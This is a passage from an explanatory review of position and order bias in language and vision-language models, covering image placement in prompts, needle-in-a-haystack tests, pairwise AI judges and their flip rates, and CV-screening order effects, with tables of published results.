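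A model that reasons before it answers has a smaller gap between the two question positions, even without other fixes. On MMStar, the gap was 19.0 points in the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B and 7.2 in the version trained to reason in writing. On RealWorldQA, the gap was only slightly smaller with reasoning, at 5.0 points instead of 6.1. Reasoning may work partly like echoing, because a model that restates the question as it reasons puts a copy of it after the image.

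### Decoding from both orders at once

Gan and colleagues run the model on both orders in parallel and combine the results for each word of the answer. They take the 16 most likely next tokens according to the image-last prompt, and give each the score

(1 − β) ln p_last + β ln p_first

where p_last and p_first are its probabilities with the image last and first. The token with the highest score becomes the next word in both runs. Suppose the image-last prompt gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, while the image-first prompt gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With β at 0.5, the scores are −1.06 for "yes" and −0.57 for "no", so the model answers "no".

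With this value of β, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on the eight collections rose from 53.4 per cent with the image last to 62.9 per cent, compared with 62.2 per cent for the image-first prompt alone. Running two prompts doubles the number of answers the model must generate in parallel and slows it down. For images in the middle of the text, the researchers give settings of 32 candidates and β = 1, which means the probabilities from the user's own order are used only to choose the candidates. These settings therefore almost guarantee the close match with the image-first results in that test.

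Abhinandan and colleagues also tried ordinary training on extra examples that mix images and text. The resulting changes in the 7-billion-parameter model's image-last scores ranged from −4.4 to +2.9 points, with no gain on average. This is limited evidence against training as a remedy, because the model had already learned to expect the image first. They suggest that training on both orders from the start might work better.

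Zhang applied the same formula to choices made without generated text and found no benefit over the image-first prompt. That prompt alone was right 70.8 per cent of the time, while the combination scored 68.0 per cent with β at 0.5 and 70.6 per cent with β at 0.75. Averaging the probabilities from the two earliest image positions scored 71.1 per cent, 0.3 points higher than the image-first prompt, but took twice the computation.

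Test-time training and decoding from two orders both require the system to build an image-first prompt, and a system that can build one could use it directly. Repeating the question is more useful when the order is already fixed, such as when a user types a question and then uploads a photograph, because the program only has to add one line after the image.

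## A sentence hidden in a long illustrated document

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a model must find one fact, the needle, in a long document about other things. The needle's depth is its position in the document, from 0 per cent at the start to 100 per cent at the end. In tests for VLMs, the document contains pictures as well as text, and the needle can be in either. The VLMs of 2024 usually did worst with facts in the middle of the text. The few results by depth published since then show uneven accuracy in several open models and almost even accuracy in Gemini 3 Pro.

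### Web pages with an added fact

The best-known test of this kind is MM-NIAH, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Needle In A Multimodal Haystack*. They joined illustrated web pages into documents of 1,000 to 72,000 tokens, with about one image for every 2,000 tokens of text and at most 36 images. They then inserted unrelated text or images, called needles. In one example, an article about green roofs in Denver includes the sentence "The pirate's treasure contains a compass", and the question asks what the treasure contains. For image needles, they pasted a cartoon into one of the pictures and asked which of four cartoons appeared in the document.

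In the retrieval task, the model must find a single needle. In the counting task, it lists the numbers mentioned in several added statements, or the number of cartoons pasted into each picture. In the reasoning task, it must combine three added statements, or answer a question about one or two added images.

For facts in text, accuracy was usually highest near the end of the document, lower near the start and lowest in the middle. Accuracy for facts in images showed no clear pattern. The researchers published these results as color maps, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy dropped in the middle. Each square of a map covers about 50 questions, which gives a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. The models tested are also old by now, and the strongest were GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

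The table shows retrieval accuracy in per cent, averaged over all depths, for the shortest documents, the longest documents and all lengths together.

| | Text, 1–2K tokens | Text, 64–72K | Text, all | Image, 1–2K tokens | Image, 64–72K | Image, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92.8 | 90.7 | 88.4 | 17.9 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| InternVL-1.5 | 99.0 | 72.7 | 89.0 | 25.0 | 26.4 | 28.0 |
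| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 98.5 | 0.0 | 38.2 | 57.3 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| People | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 98.1 |

Guessing among four cartoons gives 25 per cent accuracy. Gemini and InternVL scored about that at every length, so moving the cartoon could hardly have changed their scores. The flat result for images therefore doesn't show that their position is unimportant. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also think the models understood the images too poorly for a pattern to appear. *MileBench* (2024), an earlier test with shorter prompts, found that Qwen-VL-Chat scored somewhat lower on needles in the middle of the prompt, mainly when they were images. GPT-4V showed no such dip.

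The counting and reasoning results are harder to interpret because the researchers defined the depth of several needles as their average depth. Three needles at 0, 50 and 100 per cent have an average depth of 50 per cent, and so do three needles side by side in the middle. An average near 0 or 100 per cent requires all the needles to be close together. Low accuracy at 50 per cent could therefore mean that scattered needles are harder to combine, rather than that depth itself matters. Retrieval of a single needle is a better test of depth because it involves no averaging.

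When the question came before the document, accuracy fell to almost zero in every model, and InternVL-1.5 gave answers unrelated to the question. Most models lost much less accuracy when the question came before a single image.

### Same depth, different distance

Depth is a fraction, so it doesn't give the distance between a fact and the question at the end of the prompt. Suppose a passage of text takes 100 tokens and an image takes 1,000. The three invented documents below have their images spread evenly, and the fact is halfway through each.

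| Document | Passages | Images | Total tokens | Tokens between fact and question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mostly text | 36 | 4 | 7,600 | 3,800 |
| B, mostly images | 4 | 36 | 36,400 | 18,200 |
| C, long and mostly text | 324 | 4 | 36,400 | 18,200 |

Documents A and B both have 40 items, but the fact in B is almost five times as far from the question. If a model does worse on B, the cause could be the distance, the total length or the 32 extra images. B and C have the same length and distance but a different mix of images and text, while A and C have the same number of images but different lengths. To measure the effect of depth, an experimenter has to move the fact within one document and change nothing else.

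In MM-NIAH, longer documents also have more images. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score for counting cartoons fell from 52.1 per cent in the shortest documents to 6.4 per cent in the longest, and either the length or the number of images could be responsible. The number of images probably contributed. When asked only how many images a document contained, Gemini was right less than 10 per cent of the time if there were more than five.

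Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLongCite*, changed the number of images while keeping the same pages at the same resolution. In their test, a model answers questions and cites the images that support each statement. The citation score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of statements that the cited sources support with the share of citations that are necessary. When the researchers merged every 16 pages into one large image, Gemini 3 Pro's score on a set of long documents fell from 87.1 to 63.8.

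Merging pages into fewer images made the task harder, perhaps because the model processes a merged image row by row across several pages, so patches that are neighbors on one page end up far apart in the sequence. Merging photographs in the same way lowered Gemini's score by only 3.3 points, so the loss depends heavily on what the images contain.

The number of tokens in a document also depends on the model. Zhou and colleagues counted tokens with Qwen2.5-VL's method and limited documents to 128,000. InternVL3.5-4B turned some of the same prompts into more than 600,000 tokens, too many for the researchers' computers.

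### Five fixed lengths

In *MMLONGBENCH*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) controlled length by counting text and image tokens together. They prepared each example at five lengths, from 8K to 128K tokens (K means 1,024), by adding or removing passages and images. Their collection reuses the MM-NIAH tasks and adds others, including finding a photograph in a large album.

Of the six needle depths tested, the best one varied by model. InternVL3-14B and Ovis2-34B did best when the needle was near either end. In the 128K documents, InternVL3-8B did best with it at the very start and Qwen2.5-VL-72B with it at the very end. The two InternVL3 models differed despite belonging to the same family, so a result for one size may not hold for another. Text-only models also varied in long prompts, though most of those in *HELMET* did best with the relevant text near the end.

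Length had a large effect on every model. The table gives average scores on all the needle tasks, in per cent.

| Model | 8K tokens | 32K | 128K | Loss from 8K to 128K, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.7 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.6 | 67.5 | 57.1 | 22.5 |
| InternVL3-14B | 69.5 | 58.2 | 48.3 | 21.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.6 | 51.8 | 42.4 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 68.3 | 61.9 | 43.1 | 25.2 |

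These comparisons are better controlled than those in the original MM-NIAH because the same questions appear at every length. Longer versions still contain more images, so the losses reflect both the length and the number of images. The standard token count is also exact for only some models. It suits Qwen2.5-VL, but Gemma 3 uses far fewer tokens for a large image, so a 128K document made up mostly of large images is much shorter for Gemma 3.

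### Secrets in annual reports

In the 2025 paper *Document Haystack*, Huybrechts, Ronanki and colleagues at Amazon took 25 companies' annual reports and cut each to eight lengths between 5 and 200 pages. They added sentences such as "The secret sport is 'basketball'" in various fonts, sizes and colors. In a second version, a picture of a basketball replaced the last word. The models received each page as an image. For comparison, the researchers also gave models the text extracted from the version with fully written sentences.

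The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over all depths.

| Model | Form of the secret | 25 pages | 100 pages | 200 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | Words, in extracted text | 98.9 | 93.9 | 89.9 |
| Nova Lite | Words, on page images | 85.0 | 69.6 | 62.9 |
| Nova Lite | Words and a picture, on page images | 61.4 | 38.9 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Words, in extracted text | 99.5 | 97.1 | 91.8 |
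| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Words, on page images | 82.7 | 58.4 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Words and a picture, on page images | 67.4 | 43.5 | 38.7 |

In 200-page documents, replacing extracted text with page images lowered accuracy by 27 points for Nova Lite and 40 for Gemini. The secret's depth in the document made much less difference. When the secret was written in words on the page images, each model's accuracy was about the same at every depth. When it included a picture, Nova Lite was slightly less accurate in the middle of the document, and Gemini's accuracy showed no pattern by depth.

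Unlike the cartoon results in MM-NIAH, these flat curves are informative, because the models found many of the secrets and missed many others, so a position effect could have raised or lowered their scores. But each combination of length and depth covers only about 63 secrets, which gives a standard error of around 6 points, so the test could easily miss a small dip at any one length.

The number of tokens between a page and the question also varies widely between models. Nova Lite uses an average of 1,626 tokens per page and Gemini 2.0 Flash uses 258, so a secret halfway through a 200-page report is about 162,600 tokens from the end in Nova Lite and 25,800 in Gemini. Nova Lite's slight dip may be related to its longer sequence, but distance from the question can't fully explain it, because accuracy rose again even further away, near the start.

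Every report of 25 pages or more contains 25 competing secrets, so a 25-page report has one on every page and a 200-page report has one for every eight pages. Some secrets have similar names, such as "Animal #1" and "Animal #2", but the rest of the report contains nothing that resembles an answer. This makes the task easier than finding the answer in a list of retrieved passages that all seem relevant to a question about an image.

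### Results for newer models

Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, is the newest model whose results by depth have been described. Zhou and colleagues gave it and the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B long series of photographs, with the relevant photograph placed at one of six depths. Gemini did about equally well at every depth and length, averaging 76.8 per cent for its answers and 78.1 per cent for its citations.

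Qwen2.5-VL-7B did much worse at citing the right photograph when it was 40 to 80 per cent of the way through the document. The model's answers averaged 52.6 per cent and its citations 28.1 per cent. Some of those answers may have been guesses. The model may also have used the right photograph but given the wrong number for it, so the lower citation scores there don't prove that it overlooked images in the middle. The evidence on depth is limited for both models, with about 17 questions for each combination of depth and length.

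In May 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on MM-NIAH in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, using five fixed lengths and placing the hidden sentence, or needle, at six depths. They looked for retrieval heads, the attention heads through which the question tokens attend most to the needle. Disabling the top 5 per cent (58 heads) made the model fail at every depth and length, while disabling 58 random heads did far less damage. The model therefore seems to depend on the same small group of heads wherever the needle is.

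The most active heads changed with document length. On average across six models, only 60 per cent of the top heads for finding images in 8K documents were still among the top heads at 128K. For text, the figure was 71 per cent. This is another reason to vary length and depth separately. Disabling the heads sometimes reduced accuracy on image questions to zero, which is worse than guessing among the options, so it probably removed more than the ability to find the needle. The paper shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by depth only as a color map, without exact figures for the gap between positions.

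For VLMs released in 2026, the available results are averages over all depths. An average of 90 per cent over six depths could mean 90 per cent at each one, or 100 per cent at five and 40 per cent at the sixth. A very high average does limit how bad the worst depth can be. If there are equally many questions at each of six depths, the accuracy at the worst depth is at least

100 − 6 × (100 − average)

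or zero if this is negative. The table applies this limit to the average scores that Zhou and colleagues report for answers on their version of MM-NIAH, which mixes facts in text with facts in images. The last column assumes an even spread over six depths.

| Model | Average answer score (%) | Citation score | Lowest possible answer score at one depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.8 | 72.1 | 86.9 |
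| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.8 | 89.2 | 74.7 |
| GLM-4.6V | 95.6 | 29.5 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.7 | 70.5 | 26.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.4 | 24.9 | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro's position gap on these answers can't be more than about 13 points. For Qwen3.5-122B and Gemma-4-26B, both from 2026, the averages are compatible with either no gap or a very large one. The averages also combine text and images, so a model could have a gap for one and not the other. GPT and Claude weren't tested because they accept too few images per request.

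## Two answers shown to an AI judge

Asking people which of two models gives better answers is slow and expensive, so many developers use a third model as a judge. A program puts a question and both models' answers into one prompt, labels the answers A and B, and asks the judge which is better, sometimes allowing a tie. Developers use the verdicts to rank models, compare versions of a product and choose answers to train on.

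The order of the two answers can decide which one the judge prefers. As with passages in a longer prompt, the second answer is nearer to the last position, and only its tokens can attend to the other answer. Some of the effect may also come from a preference for a letter, since swapping the answers usually swaps their labels too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported strong position bias in every judge it tested, most of which favored the first answer.

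### The same pairs in both orders

To measure position bias, a researcher runs the judge twice on every pair of answers and swaps their order the second time. Suppose systems X and Y answer the same 100 questions. In 70 of the pairs, the same answer wins in both orders, and X wins 35 of those. In 20 pairs the judge picks whichever answer comes first, and in 10 it picks whichever comes second.

| Wins for X | X always first | X always second | Average |
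|---|---|---|---|
| 70 stable pairs | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 20 pairs that go to the first answer | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 pairs that go to the second answer | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 50 |

X beats Y by 55 to 45 or loses by the same margin, depending only on the order.

The flip rate, the share of pairs whose winner changes when the answers swap places, is 30 per cent here. The first answer wins 110 of the 200 judgments, or 55 per cent, so the net lean is only 5 points. If the 30 flipped pairs had divided equally, with 15 favouring each position, the net lean would have been zero and the flip rate still 30 per cent.

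### Fifteen judges

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, it paired the answers of 30 models with those of one small model, Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, which covers software development, it paired the answers of ten models with human ones. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, which took 4,800 runs on MT-Bench and 2,240 on DevBench.

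They used three measures. Repetition stability is the share of verdicts that match the most common one when the judge sees an identical prompt three times. Position consistency is the share of pairs with the same outcome in both orders, or 0.70 in the example above. Preference fairness gives the direction of the bias. If p pairs go to whichever answer is first and r to whichever is second, its raw value is

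r × r / (r + p) − p × p / (r + p)

which simplifies to r − p. Shi and colleagues then rescale it to run from −1, when every pair goes to the first answer, to 1, when every pair goes to the second. The example scores (10 − 20) / 100, or −0.10.

| Judge | Stability, MT-Bench | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
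| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

Even the most consistent judges on MT-Bench changed the outcome for 18 per cent of the pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. The direction of the bias varied by judge and task. GPT-4 had almost no net preference for either position on MT-Bench but favored the first answer on DevBench. Claude 3 Haiku picked whichever answer came second in both orders for about three quarters of the DevBench pairs.

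Shi and colleagues conclude that these flips are not random variation. This is convincing for GPT-4o, which almost never changed its verdict when an MT-Bench prompt was repeated but changed it in 24 per cent of cases when the answers were swapped. It is less clear for GPT-4, whose stability of 0.97 over three runs means that about 9 per cent of prompts got a different verdict in one run. Any two runs would therefore differ on about 6 per cent of prompts, so chance could account for up to a third of GPT-4's flips.

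Four judges also picked the best of three answers, with each answer appearing once in each position. GPT-4o's consistency fell from 0.76 with two answers to 0.68 with three, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 0.70 to 0.34. Some drop is unavoidable, because three verdicts have to agree instead of two.

### Why close pairs flip

A small model of the judge shows why closely matched answers are the most affected. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, split the log-odds of a verdict, the logarithm of the probability that answer A wins divided by the probability that B wins, into two parts:

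A shown first: 2θ + 2β  
A shown second: 2θ − 2β

Here θ is the judge's preference for A's content and β is its lean towards the first position. Suppose β is 0.3. If A is clearly better, with θ = 1, its chance of winning is 93 per cent in first place and 80 per cent in second, so the judge favors it either way. If A is only slightly better, with θ = 0.1, its chance is 69 per cent in first place and 40 per cent in second, so the likely winner depends on the order. β is the same in both cases, but it changes the likely winner only when it is larger than the preference for content.

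Shi and colleagues found that every judge was less consistent when the answers were closer in quality. They measured the quality gap by a system's win rate against the baseline, counting a tie or a flipped pair as half a win. Consistency was lowest for systems that won about half the time and rose towards either extreme. Part of this link is arithmetic, because if every pair flipped, the win rate would be exactly one half however different the answers were. An earlier study they cite compared flips with the gap between the two answers' scores and also found more flips where the gap was small.

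*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) provides further support. The median flip rate across its 16 judges was 9 per cent on MT-Bench and 17 per cent on the harder JudgeBench, which asks judges to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. But which pairs are close depends on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, perhaps because they could work out which answer was correct, whereas many MT-Bench comparisons are a matter of taste.

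### Judges in 2026

Norman and colleagues also measured the net lean of 21 judges on MT-Bench in March and April 2026. It ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3-8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.4 and GPT-5.4 at 8.3. Qwen3-8B was also one of the most repeatable judges, with a reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Rerunning the same prompt can't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would also score 1.

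These figures are for judges with their built-in reasoning switched off. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) let most reasoning models think briefly before giving a verdict. They tested 15 language-model judges, including Jev, the model that picks an option without writing anything. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, with 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and 350 from JudgeBench.

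| Judge | Flip rate, RewardBench (%) | Flip rate, JudgeBench (%) | JudgeBench pairs that went to the first answer in both orders | JudgeBench pairs that went to the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.3 | 34.7 | 27 | 94 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.7 | 28.3 | 83 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.4 | 24.6 | 9 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 12.9 | 8 | 37 |
| Jev | 3.7 | 11.1 | 14 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.4 | 8.7 | 14 | 16 |
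| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3 | 3.1 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 |

The bias has almost disappeared in GPT-6 Astra but is still large in several cheaper judges, which are attractive for grading in bulk. Its direction also varies by judge and by benchmark. On JudgeBench, GPT-4.1 mini mostly favored the first answer and Gemini 3 Flash the second. Qwen3-32B favored the first answer on RewardBench but the second on JudgeBench, so a correction fitted to one set of questions could worsen the bias on another.

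Reasoning may explain part of the improvement. GPT-5.4's net lean was about 1 point on both of these sets, compared with 8.3 on MT-Bench without reasoning. But these sets use different questions from MT-Bench, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's lean was about 4 points both on MT-Bench without reasoning and on JudgeBench with it.

Very low flip rates are hard to attribute to order, because judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two judges ten times on each of 80 unchanged prompts. By its measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict about 3 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 6 to 8 per cent. GPT-6 Astra changed none of its verdicts in 96 repeated requests, but that is too few to rule out a rate of 1 or 2 per cent.

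### What averaging repairs

Averaging the two orders gives X 50 wins out of 100. This corrects the ranking because each of the 30 pairs whose verdict flips with the order adds half a win to each system, so neither gains from coming first. Choosing the order of each pair at random gives the same result on average with half as many runs, but it adds noise because each of those 30 pairs becomes a coin toss. X's total then has a standard deviation of 2.7 wins.

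Averaging does not correct individual verdicts, so those 30 pairs still have no clear winner. This matters when someone acts on a single decision. A correct average over many trials does not help a party that loses a legal dispute because its case came first. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge legal disputes argued by GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed 16 to 18 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's results, depending on how long it could think, and 22 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

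If the judge gives probabilities, a program can calculate a winner for a flipped pair. Adding the log-odds from the two orders cancels β, and dividing the sum by 4 gives θ. In the close pair above, the log-odds are 0.8 and −0.4, so θ is 0.1 and A wins narrowly. With only one order, the program can't separate θ from β. The calculation assumes the lean is the same in both orders.

Li, Miao and colleagues found that averaging the judges' stated probabilities over both orders changed accuracy only slightly compared with a single run. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on the 1,850 pairs rose from 84.3 to 84.9 per cent. Averaging could change only the 230 verdicts that had flipped when the answers were swapped, and it corrected a net total of about 11. GPT-6 Astra gained 0.3 points, and GPT-OSS 120B lost 0.4.

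Another approach is to accept a winner only if it wins in both orders. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) points out that this rule discards unstable pairs without resolving them. The discarded pairs also tend to be closely matched, so the rule often fails to pick a winner in the comparisons that most need a careful judge.

A verdict that stays the same when the answers are swapped can still be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with JudgeBench's reference on 60 to 69 per cent of the stable pairs, so they were wrong on almost a third or more of these pairs even though order made no difference. They agreed with the reference on 47 to 51 per cent of the flipped pairs, where about 50 per cent is expected because exactly one of a judge's two opposite verdicts is right.

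### The cost of more answers

Comparing n systems involves n(n − 1)/2 pairs per question, so judging each pair in both orders takes n(n − 1) judgments. Two systems need 2 judgments per question, ten need 90 and thirty need 870. On the 80 questions of MT-Bench, thirty systems would need 69,600 judgments. At the average fees that Li, Miao and colleagues recorded, these would cost about $850 with GPT-6 Astra, $27 with GPT-4.1 mini and $3 with Jev.

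Shi and colleagues compared every system with one baseline, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of systems. Showing the judge a longer list of answers also saves runs, but five answers have 120 possible orders. Rotating the list so that each answer appears once in each position requires only five of these orders.

A statistical model can reduce the need to swap the order of the answers. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors, estimates each system's strength from its wins and losses. *DIAL* (2026) notes that such a model can include display order as a term, which estimates the judge's position bias from all the comparisons together. The order has to vary enough across comparisons to separate this bias from the systems' strengths.

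Another way to save money is to run the second order only where a flip is likely. Jev's confidence is a useful guide, since only 3 of its 95 flipped pairs had a confidence of 0.9 or more. GPT-4.1's confidence is not a useful guide, because 80 of its 208 flipped pairs were at that level. *Will the Judge Flip?* instead trained a simple classifier on the judge's internal vectors from a single run. For all four judges, the classifier predicted flips better than a combination of other information from the same run. This method requires access to those vectors, which companies rarely give for closed models.

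### Grading one answer at a time

If an AI judge scores each answer separately, the order of the answers can't influence it. A program then compares the scores. Grading 30 systems this way takes 30 runs per question, whereas comparing every pair in both orders takes 870.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) compared direct comparison with separate scoring, using four open models as judges. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, complex or flattering without changing its facts. The preference flipped in about 35 per cent of cases when the judges compared the answers directly and 9 per cent when they scored them separately. The researchers ran each direct comparison in both orders and combined the results, so the flips come from style rather than position. They left out GPT judges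 partly because these had a strong position bias that they couldn't average out without access to the models' probabilities.

Tripathi and colleagues also gave the judges pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93 per cent of cases when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent when comparing them directly, even though the prompt allowed ties. A judge that almost never declares a tie has to choose between equal answers on some basis other than the stated criterion, and that basis can be their position.

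Separate scores have weaknesses too. Tripathi and colleagues note that these scores can miss small differences between answers and that judges may use the scale inconsistently. Separate scoring also leaves some order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found position bias in the list of possible scores the judge chooses from, and among the criteria when a prompt has several.

### Options and images

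A model answering a multiple-choice question about an image also has to choose between options, and the image can come before or after the text. In *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen vision-language models on three sets of such questions, MMMU, CVQA and MMBench. The models' answers were sensitive to the order of the options and of the image and text. The researchers also examined how a question's difficulty, subject and type of image affected this sensitivity, and whether remedies designed for text-only questions also work for questions with images.

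Paruchuri and colleagues also applied their six-order test to the options of multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT 5.5 picked an option with different content at least once on 9 per cent of questions, Gemini-Pro 3.1 on 11 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 on 13 per cent and the smallest Qwen3.5 model on 79 per cent. Of the three collections tested, only MathVision consists of questions with images. These rates are not comparable with those from a single swap, because six orders give an answer more chances to change. In tests on Gemini, prompt changes that helped with text did not help with visual reasoning.

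Averaging answers across different orders works better for options than for image and text. The options have no correct order, so a program can rotate them through all the positions and combine the answers. Putting the image first usually gives a better answer than putting the text first, so averaging the two mixes in a worse answer. In Zhang's test of choices made without generated text, an equal mix did worse than the image-first prompt alone.

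Models also judge pairs of images. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* measured how often judges reversed their verdicts when comparing two edited versions of a picture. Qwen3.5 reversed its verdict on 60.9 per cent of pairs when the two edits swapped places, and on 10.5 per cent when it saw the same prompt again. Accepting a winner only when the judge picks it in both orders would discard most of this judge's comparisons.

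## Several job applicants in one prompt

Recruitment software can put several CVs in one prompt with a job description and ask a language model to choose, so position bias can decide who gets an interview. In one test of 22 models, the models chose the applicant listed first 63.5 per cent of the time. Some 2026 models favor the first applicant much less, and others favor the applicant listed last.

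### Order and gender in pairs of CVs

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) used language models to write ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 occupations. For each job description, Rozado gave every tested model two CVs for the same occupation, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked it to pick the better-qualified applicant. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again. The study first appeared in May 2025, so the models it tested are now old.

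Swapping the names separates the effect of gender from that of order. The woman's name came first in one run and second in the other, and each CV appeared once with each name, so any overall difference between men and women must come from the names. The CVs were paired at random, so neither position should have had better CVs on average.

In 30,690 valid choices, the models picked the first applicant 63.5 per cent of the time and the woman 56.9 per cent of the time. All 22 models favored women's names, and all but one favored the first applicant. Since the woman came first in half of the runs, these averages imply that a woman listed first won 70.4 per cent of the time (63.5 + 6.9) and a man listed first won 56.6 per cent of the time (63.5 − 6.9). First place therefore outweighed the preference for women's names. Labels mattered much less, as the models chose "Candidate A" in 52.3 per cent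 of cases when Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B".

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, also found that order had a stronger effect than gender in three older models. They first used pairs of applicants of the same gender to find which place each model favored. In mixed pairs, the applicant in that place won 92.8 per cent of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 84.3 per cent with Claude 3 Haiku and 72.3 per cent with Llama 3 8B. These rates are higher than Rozado's partly because the researchers chose CVs of similar quality, each of which had won in at least one order. The models tended to pick the first of two strong CVs but the second of two weak ones.

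The preference for the first candidate extends beyond CVs. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people for a mortgage, a promotion, asylum and other benefits, and most favored whoever appeared first in the prompt.

### Newer models

Studies of newer models used different designs from Rozado's. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models ranked groups of four candidates of varying quality for jobs, loans or emergency treatment, and could declare ties. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by an average of 0.11 places (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18), or about one place in every nine rankings. This was about twice the largest effect of race or gender, though the difference could be due to chance.

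When the four applications were identical except for a name, a hobby or a neighborhood, the five models declared a tie every time. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, show how much allowing a tie matters. They gave nine open models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, pairs of CVs that were identical except for an extra section in one on community activities and interests. When the prompt forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly picked the first CV. When it allowed them, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94 per cent of cases. For those seven, the preference for the first CV was mostly a tie-breaker when the prompt required a winner.

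A tie option doesn't always remove the effect. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four open models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs. They started with CVs that met every requirement, then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones, so they knew which CV in a pair was stronger. All four models picked the stronger CV more often when it came second. The increase was 58 per cent in Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45 per cent in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

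In these two models, the stronger CV won less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker CV was more likely to win in that order, but their prompt allowed ties, so some of the other verdicts may have been ties. The models also chose from lists of four CVs, in all 24 possible orders. The strongest CV won most often when it was last, and less often the nearer it was to the top.

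The direction of the bias therefore varies between models, as it does among AI judges. CV quality doesn't explain the difference, because Yin and colleagues found that strong CVs did better in first place, while Roy and colleagues found that CVs meeting all the requirements did better in last place. The length of the list may also matter. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which did not involve hiring, found that models chose earlier options more often as the number of options grew, even though the right answers were evenly spread across positions.

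### Place or label

When a longer list of applicants is labeled with letters, an apparent preference for the first applicant may be a preference for the letter A, as with AI judges. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (Du and Liu, 2026) separated these two effects using data from a recruitment platform with 1,198 jobs and 29,057 CVs. Each test list contained one CV that a recruiter had approved for the job and 14 random ones, labeled A to O.

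Du and Liu moved the approved CV through all 15 places. ChatGLM3-6B, a small model, did well only when that CV came first. The much larger GLM-4 did better with it at either end than in the middle. In these lists, however, the first CV was always labeled A. To measure the effect of place alone, they shuffled the letters so that no place went with a particular letter. To measure the effect of a letter alone, they kept the approved CV in the same place and changed its capital letter, while the other 14 CVs had lowercase letters in a fixed order.

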